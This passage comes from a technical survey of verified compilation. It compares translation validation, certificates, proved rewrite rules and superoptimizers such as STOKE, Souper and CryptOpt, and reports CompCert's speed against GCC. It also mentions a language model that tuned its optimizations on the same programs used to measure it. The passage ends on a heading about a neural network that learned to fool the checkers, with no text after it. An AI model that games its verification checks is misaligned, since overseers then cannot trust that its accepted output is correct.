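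Comparing only the final expressions of two blocks can miss a crash. A block that sets x to x / 0 and then to 1 ends with the same expressions as a block that just sets x to 1, but it crashes. The checker therefore also collects every operation in each block that might fail, and rejects the new block if it contains one that the old block lacked. *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler*, a set of slides by Bonneau, Boulmé and colleagues (2023), shows the same rule applied to larger blocks with exits. A scheduler may move a division from before an exit to after it, but not the reverse, because the program might have left at that exit without dividing.

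Tristan and Leroy's checkers compare expressions by their form, so they would reject replacing a × 4 with a shift by two places, or replacing a − b > a + b with b < 0, even where overflow is undefined. This doesn't matter for a scheduler, which only moves instructions around. Tristan and Leroy believed, but had not proved, that their checkers accept every correct change of this kind.

Building the two checkers took one person-year and about 11,000 lines of Coq, two thirds of them proofs. On most test programs, checking took about as long as scheduling. The exception was an implementation of the encryption standard AES, where simple scheduling took 56 milliseconds and checking took 550. Tristan and Leroy traced the risk of such slowdowns to the way their checkers stored expressions. If each instruction adds the previous result to itself, the written-out expression doubles in size each time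 and has more than a billion parts after 30 instructions. Storing each repeated part once would avoid this, but they had no Coq library for it at the time.

Optimizations that move code across loops are harder to check. In 2009, Tristan and Leroy proposed a validator for lazy code motion, which moves computations to places where they run less often. Monniaux and Six report in *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination and Loop-Invariant Code Motion* (2021) that the validator never became part of CompCert, in particular because it was too slow on large functions. One of its analyses took cubic time, so doubling the size of a function could make that analysis take eight times as long.

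In *Formally Verifying Optimizations with Block Simulations*, Gourdin, Bonneau and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by having the optimizer supply hints, which the checker only has to confirm. Some hints are invariants, facts that hold at a given point in the program. Others match parts of the new program to the corresponding parts of the old one.

A simple loop that adds up the elements of an array t, each four bytes long, computes the address of the next element as t + 4 × i in every round. A faster version keeps the address in a variable p and adds 4 each time. The hint is that p = t + 4 × i. The checker confirms that this holds at the start, when i = 0 and p = t, and that one round preserves it, since p + 4 = t + 4 × (i + 1). Symbolic execution of a single round is then enough to show that both versions load the same element. If the hint is wrong, one of these steps fails.

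In the tests published as *Artifact of the "Formally Verifying Optimizations with Block Simulations" OOPSLA'23 paper* (2023), the checkers raised no false alarms, even on large or randomly generated programs. But the same people designed the optimizer and the checker to work together. *Lazy Code Transformations in a Formally Verified Compiler* notes that standard algorithms must be modified to produce hints for the checker. A language model that rewrote code freely would have to supply such hints for each change, and for many changes no suitable hint format exists yet.

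### Certificates and the proof kernel

A certificate gives the checker more than a hint because it contains the reasoning for why the rewrite is correct. In ordinary translation validation, by contrast, the checker has to guess how the states of the two programs correspond (Namjoshi and Zuck, 2013). *Crellvm* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) added certificates to LLVM. Its modified optimizer writes out, for each line, what is true at that point and which inference rules justify it.

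In one of their examples, the original program sets x to a + 1 and later sets y to x + 2. The optimizer changes the later line to a + 3, so that x may no longer be needed. The checker keeps a list of variables that may differ between the two programs, and goes through the code as follows:

1. At the start both programs are in the same state, so the list is empty.
2. After the line for x, it records the fact from the certificate that x = a + 1.
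3. At the line for y the instructions differ, so y goes on the list.
4. The certificate names the associative law. From y = x + 2 and x = a + 1, the checker derives that y = a + 3 in the original.
5. The new program also has y = a + 3, and a is not on the list, so y comes off it.
6. When both programs then call a function with y, they pass the same value.

None of these steps needs a search or a solver, but they do depend on the inference rules. Kang and colleagues proved in Coq that their rules and their checker are sound. The proof initially failed because one rule contained an assumption they had copied from LLVM's code, that constant expressions never cause undefined behaviour. LLVM allows the constant expression 1 / (G − G), where G is an address, and this divides by zero. The optimizer could move such a division ahead of a call that never returns, so a program that used to run forever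 would now crash. The failed proof exposed a bug in LLVM as well as one in the rule.

The code that writes the certificates came to 213 lines for one major optimization and 440 for another. Kang and colleagues checked these optimizations and parts of two other passes on 5.3 million lines of C and found four bugs in LLVM, which had all gone unnoticed for seven or eight years. The certificates come from a separate run of the modified optimizer, so people still have to trust an unproved tool, llvm-diff, to confirm that this run produced the same code as the normal one.

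The most general certificate is a complete proof in a language such as Coq or Lean, which a program called the proof kernel checks. A proof assistant also contains a lot of code that helps people find proofs, and some of it may have bugs. But that code has to write out any proof it finds in elementary steps, such as applying an earlier theorem to particular values, and the kernel checks that each step follows from a small, fixed set of rules. In Liao and colleagues' system, Trivet, a language model writes proofs about LLVM rewrites for Lean's kernel to check.

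A proof can cover cases that a solver can't. In the overflow example, one proof could show that for integers of any width, a − b > a + b is equivalent to b < 0 if neither a − b nor a + b overflows. But the kernel doesn't check whether this is the right theorem for the program. If the program uses wraparound arithmetic, the theorem is still true and the kernel still accepts its proof, but the theorem doesn't cover the inputs on which the rewrite fails.

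### Choosing among proved transformations

With the last method, nobody checks the output. Developers prove a set of transformations correct once, and the proposer decides only which to apply and where. Any sequence of these transformations is correct, provided the correctness relation between the original and rewritten programs composes.

Alive proves small rewrite rules correct before generating C++ code for them to use in LLVM. Developers write each rule as two patterns, the code to match and its replacement. Alive then uses a solver to prove the rule for every permitted integer width, up to 64 bits by default. For example, one rule turns (x xor −1) + C into (C − 1) − x for any constant C. The rule is correct because flipping all the bits of x gives −x − 1, and adding C gives C − 1 − x. With C = 3333, two instructions become the single subtraction 3332 − x. When more than 300 existing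 LLVM rules were translated into Alive, eight turned out to be wrong.

Some rules apply only under a condition, such as certain bits of a variable being zero. LLVM's analyses establish such facts, and Alive relies on these analyses without checking them. So the trusted computing base includes the analyses and the code that matches patterns against the program. In the overflow example, a rule would have to match the nsw flags as well as the arithmetic.

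Even when every rewrite rule is correct, the order in which an optimizer applies them can affect the result. For example, if it first turns the multiplication in (a × 2) / 2 into a shift, a rule that cancels multiplication against division no longer matches. Equality saturation avoids choosing an order by keeping the program in an e-graph, a data structure that groups equal expressions together. Applying a rule adds a new expression to a group and deletes nothing, so the cancellation rule can still match a × 2 after the shift is added. Once the rules have nothing new to add, or the graph reaches a size limit, the optimizer picks the version it estimates to be most efficient.

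The rules have to be correct. If one wrongly puts two expressions in the same group, every later rule builds on the mistake. For example, replacing (a × 2) / 2 with a is wrong in signed 8-bit wraparound arithmetic, because when a = 100 the product wraps to −56, and half of that is −28.

Refinement is a more basic difficulty. Everything in a group must be interchangeable, but b < 0 can replace the test with nsw flags and not the reverse. If both were in one group, the optimizer could replace b < 0, which never returns poison, with the test, which sometimes does. Equality saturation can also serve as a checker, by rewriting the original program until it matches the optimized one. Lopes and colleagues mention two such tools for LLVM, LLVM-MD and Peggy, and note that they can prove only equivalence.

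### How the methods compare

All four approaches need a correct formal description of the language. They differ in what people have to trust and in where they miss good rewrites.

| Method | Trusted code | Reach | How correct rewrites get lost | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, as in Alive2 | About 23,000 lines of C++, plus Z3 and LLVM's parser | Most kinds of change within one function, with loops up to a bound | Timeouts, unsupported features | Solver time for every rewrite |
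| Proved validator | The proof assistant and the tools that turn its code into a program | The kinds of change its developers had in mind | The expressions differ in form, or a hint is missing | Months of proof work for each validator |
| Certificate, as in Crellvm | The proof assistant, its tools and llvm-diff | Whatever the inference rules can derive | A missing rule or a gap in the certificate | Code that writes certificates for each optimization |
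| Proved transformations | The rule prover, the pattern matcher and the analyses behind the conditions | Combinations of existing rules | No rule exists | A proof for each rule |

A solver is the easiest checker to use with an unpredictable proposer, such as a language model, because it needs only the two programs. But it relies on the most unproved code of any checker in the table, and it deliberately checks loops only up to a bound, so it accepts some wrong rewrites. A full proof checked by a kernel avoids both problems and can cover the widest range of rewrites, but the proposer has to find the proof, which may be harder than finding the rewrite.

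A system restricted to proved transformations would accept 100% of proposed rewrites, but only because a proved rule would cover each one.

### Why passing tests is not a fifth method

Suppose someone tests the overflow rewrite on 32-bit integers with wraparound arithmetic, using every pair in Massalin's test range of −1024 to 1024. None of the 4,198,401 pairs overflows, so the rewrite passes every test, but it is wrong on exactly half of all pairs of 32-bit integers, by the same argument as for 8 bits. Random numbers from the full range would expose the error almost at once, but the tester would have to think of using them, and other errors affect only one input in billions.

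Tests can also fail a correct rewrite. If signed overflow is undefined, the replacement is correct, but a typical processor still wraps on overflow. With a = b = 100, the unoptimized program prints "true" and the optimized one prints "false". A test that compares outputs would wrongly report a bug, because the output doesn't show that the original result was poison.

For the same reason, tests can miss damage that has not yet had any effect. Two of the bugs Kang and colleagues found replaced an address calculation with one that yields poison when the address lies outside its array. No later part of LLVM made use of the difference, so the programs kept giving correct answers and the bugs remained for eight years. The faulty replacement occurred many times in standard benchmarks. A new, correct optimization that relied on poison there could have broken those programs.

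LLVM's own unit tests are even coarser. According to Lopes and Regehr, a test for turning a division into a shift might check only that the output contains a shift. Alive2 could therefore report 121 violations in a test suite that LLVM normally passes. Of these, 15 came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that were meant to fail.

Testing proves a rewrite correct if the tests cover every input and the comparison follows the rules of refinement, but this is practical only for small inputs.

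## Speed measurements of verified compilers

CompCert provides the best evidence on how much a proof requirement reduces speed, because it and GCC compile the same C programs. Its developers proved most of its passes correct once and for all. The register allocator, which decides which values the processor keeps in registers, is instead an untrusted program, and a proved checker examines its output. CakeML, another large verified compiler, compiles a functional language related to Standard ML, so its speed can't be compared directly with GCC's.

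### CompCert against GCC

Leroy timed 17 programs of 50 to 3,000 lines on a PowerPC G5 in 2009. On average, CompCert's code took 44% as long to run as GCC 4.0.1's unoptimized code. It was 7% slower than GCC's code at -O1 and 12% slower than at -O2, and higher optimization levels made no significant difference. Results varied widely between programs. Compared with GCC's code at -O2, CompCert's took 54% longer on the AES cipher and 30% less time on a virtual machine interpreter. Leroy had to put together his own test suite because CompCert did not yet accept enough of C for the standard ones, and he considered his suite too small for definitive conclusions.

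The project has since published figures for other processors. CompCert's website compares the compiler with GCC 4 on an IBM Power7, and the manual compares it with GCC 11 on an ARM Cortex-A72. According to both, CompCert does worse on programs with a lot of matrix computation.

The most recent comparison comes from outside the CompCert project. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared CompCert 3.17 with GCC 15.2.0 at -O2 on an AMD Ryzen 9 5900X. On 29 programs from CompCert's own test suite, CompCert's code took 26% longer to run than GCC's. The comparison also included the only six programs in SPEC CPU2026, a standard benchmark suite, that are written entirely in the part of C that CompCert supports. CompCert's code took 1% longer on the database SQLite and 39% longer on the compressor Zstd. On three of the four numerical simulations it took between 52% and 59% longer,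 and on the fourth, a particle simulation called Neutron, it took 2.2 times as long. The SPEC times come from single runs on small inputs, so differences of a few percent mean little, but the gap on Neutron is far too large to be noise.

| Measurement | Processor | GCC version | CompCert's code compared with GCC's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leroy | PowerPC G5 | 4.0.1 | 7% slower than -O1, 12% slower than -O2 |
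| CompCert's website | IBM Power7 | 4 | About 10% slower than -O1, 15% than -O2, 20% than -O3 |
| CompCert's manual | ARM Cortex-A72 | 11 | About 10% slower than -O1 |
| Wang and colleagues, CompCert's tests | AMD Ryzen 9 5900X | 15.2.0 | 26% slower than -O2 |
| Wang and colleagues, SPEC programs | AMD Ryzen 9 5900X | 15.2.0 | 1% to 119% slower than -O2 |

The table's gaps at -O2, 12% and 26%, are not directly comparable. They were measured seventeen years apart on different processors and test programs, and -O2 runs a different set of passes in GCC 15 than in GCC 4.

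For many of CompCert's users, the relevant comparison is with unoptimized code, not optimized GCC code. Makers of fly-by-wire and reactor protection systems have to match the compiled code to the source. According to the slides by Bonneau and colleagues, they conventionally compile at -O0 and inspect some of the result by hand. CompCert's proof allowed engineers in these industries to turn optimization on, and its code runs in roughly half the time of the -O0 code. *Formally verified compilation*, a page by AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, quotes a 2018 report from the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen. MTU calculated that the worst-case load on its processor was about 28% lower with CompCert than with its conventional compiler.

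### Missing proofs and forbidden changes

Most of the gap probably comes from optimizations that nobody has added to CompCert with a proof. According to its manual, CompCert does not yet perform loop optimizations. Leroy explains that the developers wanted a proof covering the whole compiler, so they spent their time on the passes that every compiler needs. Many advanced optimizations also work on static single assignment form, in which each variable receives its value at exactly one place in the code. Leroy postponed using this form because its meaning is hard to formalize and because single assignment is a property of a whole function, which makes it awkward to use in a proof about one instruction.

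The SPEC results fit this explanation. Numerical simulations spend most of their time in loops over arrays, which GCC can unroll, reorder or vectorize, while a database mostly follows pointers and branches. The results don't show how much of the gap is due to vectorization, though, because GCC ran with all of its -O2 passes.

Some changes are not allowed because they alter the program's results. Many processors can compute a × b + c in one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, a and b are both 1.01, and c is −1.02. With separate instructions, the product 1.0201 rounds to 1.02 and the result is 0. The combined instruction gives 0.0001. GCC uses such instructions, but CompCert normally avoids them. For the 2009 benchmarks, Leroy let CompCert use them too, to make the comparison fair, so the 12% does not include the slowdown from avoiding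 them.

Other changes are forbidden to every correct compiler. For example, reading from memory can crash a program, so a compiler must not move a read ahead of the test that guards it. Bonneau and colleagues show how this rule slows a loop that adds up the elements of an array on a Kalray processor. With ordinary reads, each iteration takes 8 cycles. The processor also has a read instruction that returns a default value instead of crashing, so the read can start before the test and each iteration takes 6 cycles. GCC must follow the same rule, so the rule does not explain why CompCert is slower than GCC.

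CompCert already has a proved inlining pass. The proof holds whichever functions the compiler chooses to inline, so developers can improve the choice without proving anything new. Wang and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek 4.1 Flash try to speed up the code produced by the original CompCert and by a port of it. The model kept only changes to the rules for making such choices, mainly about what to inline. The compiled programs became about 1% faster with the original and about 3% faster with the port.

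### What validated passes won back

Standard CompCert emits instructions in roughly the order of the source code. Many desktop processors reorder instructions themselves, so they lose little speed. An in-order processor stalls whenever the next instruction has to wait for a result. The problem is worst on VLIW processors, which rely on the compiler to pack instructions into bundles that run at the same time. Cyril Six's thesis, *Optimized and Formally Verified Compilation for a VLIW Processor*, reports that CompCert's code runs at half the speed of GCC's -O2 code on such a processor.

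In 2008, Tristan and Leroy proved the correctness of a checker for instruction scheduling, but CompCert never adopted it because the expressions it compared could grow exponentially. Six, Boulmé and Monniaux solved this problem in *Certified and Efficient Instruction Scheduling* (2020) by storing each repeated expression only once, using a method they proved correct. *Formally Verified Superblock Scheduling* extended the approach to superblocks, stretches of code with one entrance and several exits, so that instructions can also move across branches.

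These passes belong to Chamois CompCert, a version of the compiler developed at Verimag, a laboratory in Grenoble. Bonneau and colleagues published these averages for it in 2023:

| Processor | Cycles compared with Chamois without CSE3 and unrolling | Cycles compared with GCC -O2 | Range across programs, compared with GCC -O2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARM Cortex-A53 | −16% | +10% | −23% to +87% |
| Rocket (RISC-V) | −10% | +29% | 0% to +184% |
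| Intel Xeon | −21% | +21% | −3% to +189% |
| Kalray KV3 (VLIW) | −11% | +8% | −13% to +88% |

On the VLIW processor, code from verified compilers went from about half the speed of GCC -O2 code to within 8% of it, although the two figures may have been measured on different programs.

CSE3 is a pass that reuses results the program has already computed. Together with unrolling, it can move work out of a loop. The compiler puts a copy of the loop's first iteration before the loop. That copy performs any computation whose result never changes, and CSE3 removes the computation from all later iterations. The gains in the table can't come from scheduling alone, although the slides show it right after explaining the scheduler. The largest gain is on the Xeon, which the slides don't list among the processors with a scheduler.

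Monniaux and Six give results for 21 programs on the KV3. With CSE3 and the loop changes, the verified code was faster than GCC 7.5.0's -O1 code on 20 of them and its -O2 code on three. On *cholesky*, a matrix factorization, adding the loop changes to CSE3 cut the running time by a further 18%, to within about 4% of GCC -O2. On *correlation*, the one program where GCC -O1 was faster, none of the verified passes made any difference, and the verified code took almost twice as long as GCC's -O2 code.

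Gourdin and colleagues later added lazy code motion and strength reduction, which GCC already performs at -O1. Strength reduction replaces the multiplication used to compute an array address with an addition in each loop iteration. This helps more on RISC-V, where a simple compiler needs a multiplication or shift and then an addition before each array access, than on processors that can do that arithmetic as part of the access. One example in the Verimag slides is a loop that multiplies two arrays of complex numbers and sums the products. Its RISC-V version takes 16 instructions per iteration, none of which recomputes an address from the loop counter.

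A validated pass can help most where a program repeats a pattern that the compiler handles badly. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, found such a pattern in reactor safety software from the French company Framatome. The software stores each signal as a small structure and copies long lists of these structures one at a time. CompCert kept each copy as a single, indivisible operation until the end of compilation, so no optimization could change it.

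Berard and Kreckel added an untrusted pass that merges neighbouring copies, and extended a proved checker to confirm each merger. The pass attaches a list of the original copies as a hint. They also let the compiler move more bytes at once where the data's position in memory allows it. On 82 processors of a real safety system, the functions that route input signals became 1.64 times as fast on average. Sorting the signals so that more copies were adjacent made these functions a further 1.16 times as fast, for a total speedup of 1.90 times. These figures cover only the routing functions. The change also reduced the amount of trusted code, because a proved pass took over most of the work of an unproved one.

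### Validating GCC and LLVM

Translation validation takes a fast production compiler and checks its output. Necula tested this on GCC as it compiled the 5,909 functions in its own source code. For each pass, the validator generated equations that must hold if the pass preserved the program's meaning, typically about 1.6 million.

| GCC pass | Equations left unsolved | Minutes to validate on a 400 MHz Pentium Pro |
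|---|---|---|
| Branch optimization | 1.3% | 8.4 |
| Common subexpression elimination | 3.5% | 7.3 |
| Loop optimization | 3.2% | 17.3 |
| Register allocation | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| Instruction scheduling | 0.01% | 8.8 |

Necula found false alarms in only about 10% of functions, even for the passes that caused trouble, so the unsolved 3.5% of equations must have been concentrated in a few places. A typical function had about 270 equations, so if the failures had been spread evenly, almost every function would have raised a false alarm. The failures were probably concentrated because the validator sometimes misidentified how a pass had changed the branches, and one such mistake produced many wrong equations. Most of these mistakes involved loop unrolling, which the validator was not yet designed to handle.

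The validator also caught two known GCC bugs, but for one of them, in a program of only 100 lines, it raised three false alarms along with the real one.

In Lopes and colleagues' 2021 study of LLVM, Alive2 proved only about 22% of the changed functions correct, or 47% if functions with unsupported features are excluded. At one minute each, the timeouts alone would have taken at least 91 hours of processor time. *Some Goals for High-impact Verified Compiler Research*, the essay on Regehr's blog, predicts that validation with solvers will take well over ten times as long as compilation. It suggests a shared cache of results, because most of a program's code stays the same from one build to the next.

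Necula wrote rules to match what GCC's passes were known to do, while Alive2 works from the semantics of LLVM IR and has to handle undef and poison. Because of this difference, the two studies do not show that validation got worse between 2000 and 2021. Neither study timed programs after undoing the changes that the validator could not confirm, so neither shows how much this fallback would have slowed the programs.

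### Proof effort and the remaining gap

The speed of a verified compiler depends partly on how much proof work people have been able to do. Leroy estimated that the 2009 version took about two person-years, and its specifications and proofs were about six times as long as the compiler's code. Leroy also conjectured that, for several further optimizations, a checker would be easier to prove correct than the optimization itself. The passes from Verimag support this, but each still took specialists months or years.

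Wang and colleagues had a language model do that labour. After porting CompCert from Coq (now called Rocq) to Lean, they gave GPT-6-astra 24 hours to make the compiled programs faster without breaking the correctness proof. Working alone, the model added three optimizations with proofs: loop unrolling, instruction scheduling, and path splitting, which copies code so that the compiler can specialize it for different routes through the program. The 29 test programs ran in 11.7% less time than with the original CompCert, which cut the gap to GCC -O2 from 26% to about 11%.

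About two percentage points of the improvement across all the benchmarks came from the port, which was already slightly faster than the original before the model began. The model also tuned its changes on the programs that Wang and colleagues used to measure them, so other programs may gain less. Given the same time on the Rocq version, the model achieved only a 2.3% improvement and added no new proved pass. Wang and colleagues ran one attempt in each version, so the difference may be partly luck.

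On the SPEC programs, the gains did not track the size of GCC's lead over CompCert. On SQLite, where GCC had almost no lead, the model's version cut running time by about 10% and ran faster than GCC's. It cut running time by about 11% on TeaLeaf, a heat simulation where GCC's lead was the second largest, but by less than 4% on Neutron, where GCC's code takes less than half as long as CompCert's.

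## Experiments with superoptimizers: random search, solvers and reinforcement learning

CompCert can apply only the optimizations that somebody has written for it. A superoptimizer searches through possible programs directly, so it doesn't need a list of optimizations. Researchers have used random edits, solvers and neural networks for the search, and the checks on the results range from a machine-checked proof to a handful of tests.

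### Random edits: STOKE

*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, which rewrites x86-64 machine code by random edits. An edit can change an instruction's operation or one of its operands, swap two instructions, or replace or delete a whole instruction. STOKE gives each candidate a score, where lower is better, that combines the number of wrong bits in its output, penalties for crashes and an estimate of its running time.

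STOKE always keeps an edit that lowers the cost. It keeps one that raises it by d with probability e^(−0.1d), which is 37% for an increase of 10 and less than 1% for an increase of 50. Because it sometimes accepts worse code, the search can continue when no single edit lowers the cost.

The exact checker, which uses an SMT solver, could run well under 100 checks a second, while an emulator could run nearly 500,000 tests a second. STOKE therefore calls the checker only when a candidate passes every test (32 by default). If the checker finds an input on which the candidate fails, that input becomes a new test. Schkufza and colleagues found that a few such failures were enough to make the tests a reliable guide for the search.

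When the search started from compiled code, it mostly rediscovered what GCC does at -O3. To find different algorithms, STOKE also starts from random instructions. It first searches only for correct code, then makes that code faster. This worked on a multiplication routine from the cryptography library OpenSSL. GCC's -O3 version had 27 lines and built a 128-bit product from four smaller multiplications. STOKE found an 11-line version that used a single multiplication instruction, ran 1.6 times as fast and was slightly faster than OpenSSL's hand-written assembly.

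Across 28 small benchmarks, STOKE's code generally matched the code compilers produced at their best settings and sometimes beat it. In one benchmark, a function cycles through three values, and its C source uses bit tricks to avoid branches. GCC translated the tricks literally into 15 instructions, while STOKE's version used five, two of them conditional moves.

The search, the checker and the language all limited these results. STOKE used a large subset of the nearly 400 x86-64 operations, but its rewrites could have at most 50 instructions and no loops. In a program with loops, it could only improve the code between jumps.

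The search also fails when a partly correct program scores no better than a wrong one. Schkufza and colleagues give the example of rounding a number up to the next power of two. The correct answer has a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns 0 gets all but one bit right, although it contains no part of the solution.

The solver did not finish when a formula contained two or more 64-bit multiplications, so the checker treated multiplication as an unknown function and assumed little more than that equal inputs give equal results. It could therefore reject a correct rewrite that depended on another property of multiplication.

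### Solvers: Souper and Minotaur

A solver can also do the searching. Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer*, built Souper, which works on LLVM IR. It picks a value that the program computes, collects the instructions that lead to it and looks for a cheaper way to compute it:

1. Ask the solver to connect some instructions so that they give the right result on particular inputs.
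2. Ask whether this candidate gives the right result on every input.
3. If it doesn't, exclude the candidate and return to step 1.

Souper first tries to replace the value with a constant or an existing variable, then with one new instruction, then with two, and so on. The solver can detect a simple result even when the code computes it across several branches. One example takes a number, adds 3, 2, 1 or 0 to it depending on its remainder when divided by 4, and returns the last two bits of the sum. The result is always 3, so Souper replaces it with that constant.

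Souper supports 51 integer instructions. It does not model memory, floating-point numbers, vector instructions or loops, so it stops collecting instructions when it reaches one of these. On a standard set of 25 bit-manipulation puzzles, it found 18 of the answers.

When Souper ran automatically inside LLVM, Sasnauskas and colleagues let it insert only constants, because they couldn't reliably tell whether other replacements would improve the code. They used it to compile Clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, and the resulting Clang binary was 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower. Of twelve SPEC benchmarks, five became faster and seven slower, and the overall score fell from 36.3 to 36.0.

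The code became slower after correct rewrites were applied, so neither rejected rewrites nor a failed search explains these slowdowns. Sasnauskas and colleagues had not found the cause, but they did find out why seven of the twelve programs unexpectedly grew in size. Replacing values with constants made some functions appear simple enough to inline, so LLVM copied them into more places. With inlining turned off, all twelve programs became smaller. Souper's checker confirmed that each rewrite was correct, but nothing measured whether it helped the whole program.

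Souper was more useful as a source of ideas for compiler developers. It examined 15,846 patterns from the Windows kernel and found more efficient versions of 935. Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler already made many of these improvements. Developers chose 40 of the rest, generalized them by hand, checked the general rules with Alive and added them to the compiler. These additions shrank the kernel by about 0.1%.

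Compiling LLVM and Clang with Souper took 88 minutes the first time, compared with 13 minutes without it. Souper stores its results, so a repeat build took 14 minutes.

The check could also fail. Sasnauskas and colleagues traced one miscompiled program to a wrong answer from the solver Z3. When they used Souper to optimize LLVM itself, the resulting version failed 92 of about 17,000 tests. They suspected that LLVM's source code relied on undefined behaviour, whose effects a correct rewrite may change, but they lacked strong evidence.

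*Minotaur* (Liu, Mada and Regehr, 2023) extends the approach to vector instructions, for both integers and floating-point numbers, and formally verifies every rewrite it produces. On an Intel Cascade Lake processor, it sped up the benchmarks of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, by 7.3% on average and 13% at most. On SPEC CPU 2017, the average speedup was 1.5% and the largest was 4.5%.

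These gains suggest that Souper missed some useful rewrites because of its restricted language. The two studies used different benchmarks, though, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from vector instructions. Later experiments with language models use both tools as baselines.

### CryptOpt: random search with a proved checker

The clearest success so far comes from elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures web connections and Bitcoin transactions. It needs arithmetic on numbers hundreds of bits long, which must be split across several 64-bit registers. This arithmetic takes much of the running time, so programmers often write it by hand in assembly.

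*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) replaced hand-written assembly with assembly found by an untrusted random search and verified by a checker proved correct in Coq. It starts from code generated by Fiat Cryptography, a Coq program that produces arithmetic routines and proofs that they are correct. CryptOpt translates a routine into assembly by choosing the instructions and the order of operations at random. It then repeatedly changes one choice, measures the speed of the old and new versions on the actual processor, and keeps the new one if it is no slower.

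Each run makes 200,000 changes. The first 20,000 are split evenly among 20 starting points, and the best of the 20 gets the remaining 180,000. Searching for and checking all 18 routines took between 20 and 40 hours per machine.

A small example shows how much the order of operations can matter. When an addition overflows its register, the processor records the extra 1 in its carry flag, and the next addition overwrites the flag. In the first version, another addition comes between the one that produces a carry and the one that uses it, so the program has to save the carry and fetch it back later. CryptOpt moves one addition up by one place, so the program no longer has to save the carry. It also replaces an unsuitable addition instruction. Together, the two changes reduce the code from 17 instructions to 11.

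The checker examines only the final winner. It compares the original routine and the assembly by symbolic execution, as Tristan and Leroy's checkers do, but it also applies rules of arithmetic. For example, it sorts the terms of a sum, removes zeros, and uses upper limits on values to show that certain carries are 0. It puts expressions it finds equal at the same place in an e-graph, and accepts the assembly if the two programs' outputs are at the same place.

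This made a general solver unnecessary. Kuepper and colleagues had found existing solvers too slow for such wide numbers, and proving a whole solver correct would have been a large project. The final theorem refers only to the original mathematical routine and the meaning of x86-64 assembly, so nobody has to trust the search or the details of the checker.

Kuepper and colleagues compared CryptOpt with GCC 12.1.0 and Clang 15.0.6 at -O3 on ten AMD and Intel processors. Across all 18 routines, CryptOpt's code was on average 1.74 times as fast as GCC's and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's. These are the results for multiplication:

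| Number system | Average instructions | Speedup over Clang | Speedup over GCC | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poly1305 | 73 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.07 s |
| Curve25519 | 173 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.29 s |
| NIST P-256 | 206 | 1.70 | 2.61 | 1.07 s |
| secp256k1 (Bitcoin) | 228 | 1.80 | 2.62 | 1.78 s |
| Curve448 | 550 | 1.19 | 0.98 | 3.02 s |
| NIST P-521 | 575 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 3.14 s |
| NIST P-384 | 580 | 1.45 | 2.49 | 29.09 s |
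| SIKEp434 | 968 | 1.70 | 2.43 | 315.23 s |

CryptOpt's code was slightly slower than GCC's on Curve448 and P-521. Kuepper and colleagues suspect that a single change to such long routines affects the running time too little to guide the search. Length can't be the whole explanation, because P-384 has about as many instructions as P-521, and CryptOpt's P-384 code was 2.49 times as fast as GCC's.

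Hand-written assembly was much harder to beat. Kuepper and colleagues put CryptOpt's arithmetic into existing cryptographic libraries and measured a set of complete curve operations:

| Curve | Implementation of the arithmetic | Processor cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Curve25519 | OpenSSL's first assembly version | 530,000 |
| Curve25519 | The same with CryptOpt | 524,000 |
| Curve25519 | OpenSSL's second assembly version | 455,000 |
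| Curve25519 | The same with CryptOpt | 461,000 |
| Curve25519 | Assembly from the HACL* library | 452,000 |
| secp256k1 | Bitcoin library's assembly | 547,000 |
| secp256k1 | Bitcoin library's C code | 530,000 |
| secp256k1 | The same library with verified CryptOpt code | 527,000 |

For secp256k1, the verified code used about 4% fewer cycles than the hand-written assembly but less than 1% fewer than the library's C code. The 2.62 in the first table is much larger partly because it measures multiplication alone and compares against different C code compiled with GCC. In a separate test, CryptOpt optimized arithmetic taken from the Bitcoin library's C code. The result was 1.04 times as fast as the library's assembly, but the checker could not verify it because no matching Fiat Cryptography code existed.

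HACL* remained the fastest for Curve25519 on average. Its assembly interleaves two arithmetic operations to keep the processor busy, and CryptOpt did not yet support routines of that form. CryptOpt's input language, rather than its checker, ruled out this optimization. On the three newest Intel processors tested, however, CryptOpt had the fastest code for both curves. Its search adapts to a new processor by measuring how fast code runs on it, while people have to retune hand-written code.

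Kuepper and colleagues also tried STOKE on the same routines. It searched from random instructions for more than three days without finding a correct version. In the runs that started from compiled code, some routines used an instruction that STOKE lacked, and on most of the others it ran out of time or produced broken or incorrect assembly. It succeeded only on squaring in secp256k1, where its code was about 6% faster than GCC's but 73% slower than CryptOpt's.

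### Why cryptographic arithmetic suits the design

Cryptographic code avoids branches and memory addresses that depend on secret data, because differences in timing could reveal a key. CryptOpt's input language has no branches and no explicit memory accesses, so its checker doesn't have to handle the loops that defeat other checkers or determine whether two addresses refer to the same place. Ordinary compilers also have fewer ways to improve such code, since many of their optimizations concern branches.

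CryptOpt makes only changes that preserve the meaning of the code, so it compares programs that should all be correct, whereas STOKE has to find correct programs among a vast number of wrong ones. This lets CryptOpt handle routines of more than 1,000 instructions. The checker still matters because the optimizer could contain a bug, but the checker doesn't have to handle arbitrary rewrites. Kuepper and colleagues designed the two parts to support the same changes, so false rejections should not lead to slower code. Because it is limited to these changes, CryptOpt cannot discover an entirely different algorithm, the way STOKE did for OpenSSL's multiplication.

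The checker's theorem does not cover timing, but the checker rejects every jump and accepts memory accesses only at fixed distances from known addresses. The path that accepted code follows and the addresses it reads therefore can't depend on the key, which removes two common sources of timing leaks.

A few short routines also account for much of the running time in this domain, and a library can use the same routine for years. Hours of search and minutes of checking are therefore reasonable for these routines, but they would be impractical for every function in a large program that changes daily.

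### A neural network that learned to fool the checkers

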